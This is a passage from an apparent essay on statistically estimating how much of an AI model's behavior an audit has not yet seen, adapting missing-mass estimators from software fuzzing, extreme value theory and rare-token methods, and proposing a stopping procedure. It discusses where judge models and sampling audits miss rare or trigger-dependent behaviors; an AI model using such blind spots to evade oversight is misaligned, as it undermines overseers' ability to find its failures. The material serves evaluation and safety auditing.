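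This estimate is less reliable than the missing mass. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, it gives a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392, more than the second estimate. Microsoft explains why no formula can solve this problem. If a program has 100 bugs that each appear once in 1,000 inputs and another 100 that each appear once in a billion, early results look exactly as if the second group didn't exist. That group makes up half of all the bugs but adds only one in ten million to the missing mass.

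Böhme and Falk's data suggest that real programs have long tails of this sort. Each doubling of machines adds about the same number of discoveries, so the number of machines must grow exponentially for discoveries to grow linearly. On 263 programs from Google's public fuzzing service, a straight line relating discoveries to the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 98% of the variation, and it explained about 97% for known vulnerabilities in a set of 25 programs. If raising the number of machines from 25,000 to 2.5 million revealed five more bugs in a month, finding another five in the same time would take 250 million machines.

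They simulated the extra machines by recording when each discovery happened and dividing the times by two, four, eight and so on, as if the machines could share everything instantly. The real computing requirements would be higher. The pattern also varied. For three of the six programs they fuzzed with AFL, each doubling added fewer new seeds than the one before, and in a three-month run on the XML library libxml2, code coverage unexpectedly began to grow faster partway through.

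The law holds because the probabilities of different discoveries range over many orders of magnitude. A sample of n inputs finds nearly every bug much more common than 1 in n and almost none that are much rarer. Doubling n halves that threshold. If about as many bugs have probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, and so on for each further halving, then each doubling of n finds about the same number of new bugs. Böhme and Falk reproduced the pattern in simulations of 1,000 species with probabilities spread out this way. The law fails if all species are equally common or if only one is left to find.

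Under such an even spread, f₁ stays constant as the sample grows. The missing mass is then f₁/n, which halves with each doubling, and each doubling reveals about 0.69·f₁ new kinds. For the auditor with 25 kinds seen once, this agrees with Böhme's formula at first and then departs from it:

| Sample grows from | New kinds if only 31 remain | New kinds with an endless tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 17 | 17 |
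| 20,000 to 40,000 | 11 | 17 |
| 40,000 to 80,000 | 3 | 17 |

The auditor can't tell from the first 10,000 transcripts which column is right, so there is good reason to follow ecologists' usual advice not to extrapolate beyond twice the sample. But the auditor can watch how f₁ changes as the sample grows. Lee and Böhme's data include both a slow decline and a steep one. When they fuzzed the font library FreeType, the number of runs containing something seen only once was 71 after a minute and 59 after 24 hours. For the image library libpng, it fell from 44 to 6. Nobody knows which pattern a language model's behaviors would follow, though a long tail is more likely because users ask for such varied things.

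### What counts as a kind

Like the count of kinds, the estimate of missing mass depends on how finely the judge divides the replies. It is 100% if the judge treats every reply as its own kind, because f₁ then equals n, and zero if the judge puts all replies into one kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using recordings from wearable motion sensors. They first sorted the recordings by activity, such as walking, and then also by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement. As the number of kinds rose from 14 to 44 and then to 78, the estimated share of use for which the data contained too few examples also rose. With still finer divisions, about 95% of use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. The recordings were the same throughout, so a figure for missing mass means little without the rule used to divide the replies.

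A reply can also show several kinds of behavior at once. Lee and Böhme describe an imaginary program that has run 99 times, with four pieces of code seen only once. The 100th run follows a rare path through about 1,000 new pieces, which raises f₁/n to 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once, rather than the pieces themselves. In this example, that gives 3 runs out of 100, or 3%.

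The correction worked well on eight real programs. After 24 hours of fuzzing FreeType, 425 pieces of code had appeared only once, but they came from 59 runs. In the next 24 hours, 58 runs reached new code. Across the eight programs, the corrected estimate's median error was a fifth of the original's, and a tester using the original to decide when to stop would have wasted about seven times as much time as one using the corrected estimate. Estimates for language models need the same correction, because one bizarre transcript can easily receive a dozen labels. If the 25 kinds seen once all came from ten transcripts, the estimate would fall from 0.25% to 0.1%.

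The judge's mistakes also affect the estimate. As Böhme notes in his paper on assurance, a statistical guarantee covers only the failures that the oracle can recognize. If the judge misses half of all instances at random, f₁/n estimates the chance that the judge will report a new kind in the next reply, which is half the chance that the reply contains one. Kinds that the judge can't recognize don't affect the estimate. False positives inflate it, because most of them are recorded as kinds seen only once, which raises f₁.

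### Samples that are not independent

The derivation assumes that the auditor draws every sample independently from the same distribution. Collecting many replies to each prompt breaks this assumption and can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the model has 1,000 behaviors like B. Each appears in half the replies on its own topic, and each topic makes up 1 in 20,000 prompts. The table compares two ways of collecting 100,000 replies.

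| | 100,000 prompts, one reply each | 1,000 prompts, 100 replies each |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviors found | about 918 | about 49 |
| Behaviors seen exactly once | about 205 | 0 |
| Estimated missing mass | 0.2% | 0% |
| True missing mass | 0.2% | 2.4% |

In the second sample, each behavior appears about 50 times or not at all, so none appears exactly once. The estimate therefore suggests that the search is finished, even though it has missed 95% of the behaviors. The auditor can fix this by counting how many prompts produce each behavior instead of how many replies contain it. About 48 behaviors appear under exactly one prompt, and 48/1,000 correctly gives a 4.8% chance that the next prompt will reveal a new behavior.

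A search that follows up on its own discoveries causes a similar problem, known as adaptive bias. When a greybox fuzzer saves an input that reached new code, its later inputs become more likely to reach whatever lies beyond. The earlier inputs, which had little chance of getting there, still count in n and make the estimate too low. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the true risk here. A tester who trusts them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

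Böhme was more optimistic in 2018, when he found that the estimates were reasonably accurate over 8.2 months of fuzzing six programs with AFL. The problem still appeared in the libjpeg-turbo campaign. Ten minutes in, his formula predicted that coverage would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. The 2021 study deserves more weight because it examined adaptive bias directly.

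Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction. One uses only the data collected since the fuzzer last saved a seed, but it still sometimes underestimates. The better one makes a separate estimate for each seed and averages them, weighted by how often the fuzzer will use each seed next. Suppose an auditor has 9,900 replies to ordinary prompts, with ten kinds seen once, and 100 replies to variations of one strange prompt, with ten others seen once. Pooling the replies gives an estimate of 20/10,000, or 0.2%. If the search now divides its effort equally between the two sources, the better estimate is the average of 0.1% and 10%, or about 5%.

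That figure describes what the search will find next, which helps with planning, but not what users will encounter. To estimate that, the auditor needs a separate random sample of user prompts. Even a perfect estimate from such a sample becomes outdated when usage changes. If 1% of future conversations are of a type the sample didn't include, the missing mass could rise by as much as one percentage point. Behavior C adds nothing to the missing mass until someone builds a product whose system prompt contains its trigger.

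### Probability and severity

A missing mass of 0.25% could consist entirely of harmless verbal habits, or it could include instructions for a poison. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each kind's probability by how much harm it would do. That works for kinds with only a few examples, but nobody can assign a weight to an unseen kind.

A large audience makes this worse. With a missing mass of 1 in 100,000, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would show users about 1,000 unfamiliar replies daily. Even a very low estimate therefore gives little reassurance about rare disasters. An auditor worried about a particular disaster should describe it and test for it directly.

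### Forecasting a behavior that has a name

Once somebody has described a behavior, other methods can estimate how often it will occur, even if it is too rare to appear in a sample. In 2025, Erik Jones and other researchers at Anthropic published one that uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They estimate the probability that each test prompt elicits the behavior, for example from the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a large service will eventually receive a few prompts with much higher ones.

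The method forecasts the probability, p, that the worst of n prompts elicits the behavior. The researchers convert each prompt's probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score, using only the highest scores. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the expected score of the worst prompt. Under this fit, the worst prompt's −ln p falls as a power of n. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of eliciting the behavior, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then −ln p has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9, and should halve again with each further hundredfold increase in prompts. The worst of a million prompts would have a chance of about 3%, and the worst of 100 million about 18%.

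The researchers' forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. But the method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. A small group of much more dangerous prompts could make that assumption false, just as Microsoft's second group of bugs makes extrapolation fail in fuzzing. Software testers have started to use the same statistics. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies them to differential fuzzing, which looks for differences in a program's behavior on similar inputs, to assess the risk that a longer run would reveal larger differences.

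Wu and Hilton worked on a narrower problem, which Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, took up again. The goal is to estimate the probability that a chosen token will be the model's top choice for the next one, given a random input. Parulekar and Liu studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They compared two approaches from Wu and Hilton's work:

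- Importance sampling, applied here to inputs instead of replies, searches for inputs that produce the token and reweights them. For the rarest tokens, it often finds no such input and returns an estimate of zero.
- The activation method never looks for an input. It records the model's final activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts, one in the direction that favors the token and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million artificial activations to check. This treats the two parts as independent, which they usually aren't, and tends to overestimate rare events.

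Parulekar and Liu also object to how researchers had scored these methods. The usual score is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An auditor could not do that, because the auditor is still trying to find the true probability. Parulekar and Liu use a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

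It also introduces a third method, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method starts with a set of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each stage and it takes nine stages to reach the token, the estimate is (1/10)^9, or one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the activation method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a model with two. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the activation method could do better, because its errors are mostly overestimates.

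These models are tiny, and a single token is much simpler than a behavior such as flattery, so the results are far from a practical audit. A more basic limit is that all of these methods require the behavior as an input. Jones's method needs a description or a sample text to calculate the probabilities, and the others need a token. Running the token methods on every token in the vocabulary would produce a long list of probabilities without indicating which ones are odd.

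### When to stop

Böhme's paper on assurance describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification rules don't specify how much fuzzing is enough, and the company told him the decision is mostly based on experience. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues describe a more explicit policy of stopping when discoveries fall below a set rate, such as ten new branches in 15 minutes.

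For an auditor, the equivalent measure is the cost of finding the next new kind of behavior. If generating and checking a reply costs one cent, finding one costs about $4 at a missing mass of 0.25% and about $1,000 at a missing mass of 0.001%. When another method can find new kinds for less, the auditor should switch from plain sampling to that method, as in Böhme and Paul's hybrid strategy.

However, a missing-mass estimate that triggers the decision to stop will tend to be too low. An auditor who checks it after every batch will sometimes stop because of a lucky dip. A fresh sample corrects for this, which suggests the following procedure:

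1. Before starting, write down the source of the prompts, the judge's instructions, the rule for what counts as one kind, and the missing mass at which to stop.
2. Draw prompts at random and collect one reply to each. After every batch, count the replies that contain a kind seen only once and divide by the total. If there are none, use one instead of zero, as Lee and Böhme do.
3. When the result falls below the chosen level, freeze the list of kinds and draw a fresh sample of a size fixed in advance. Count the replies that show anything not on the list, and calculate the upper limit from that count.
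4. Have people read a random selection of the replies that the judge considered ordinary. If they read 300 and find nothing the judge missed, it is still possible that the judge overlooks something in up to 1% of such replies.
5. Spend the rest of the budget on unusual system prompts, altered models and leads from the first sample, and report those results separately.

The fresh sample doesn't reduce the chance of a discovery, since its replies can reveal new behaviors too. In the running example, the auditor could use 70,000 samples for the second step and 30,000 for the third. Together they still have a 92% chance of including behavior B. If the 30,000 contain nothing new, the missing mass is below 1 in 10,000. B could still be unseen within that limit, since it appears in only 1 in 40,000 replies and has a 47% chance of being absent from the fresh sample.

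For the smaller audit of 10,000 transcripts, followed by 10,000 fresh ones of which 25 showed something new, an honest report could read:

The auditor drew 20,000 prompts at random from one month of user conversations and collected one reply to each. A judge model sorted the replies by kind of behavior, using the published instructions. In the second half of the sample, 25 replies showed a kind of behavior absent from the first half. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.35% of replies to prompts like these show a kind of behavior that the judge can recognize and the first half missed. This limit does not apply to other sources of prompts, and it does not measure how harmful the missed behaviors might be.
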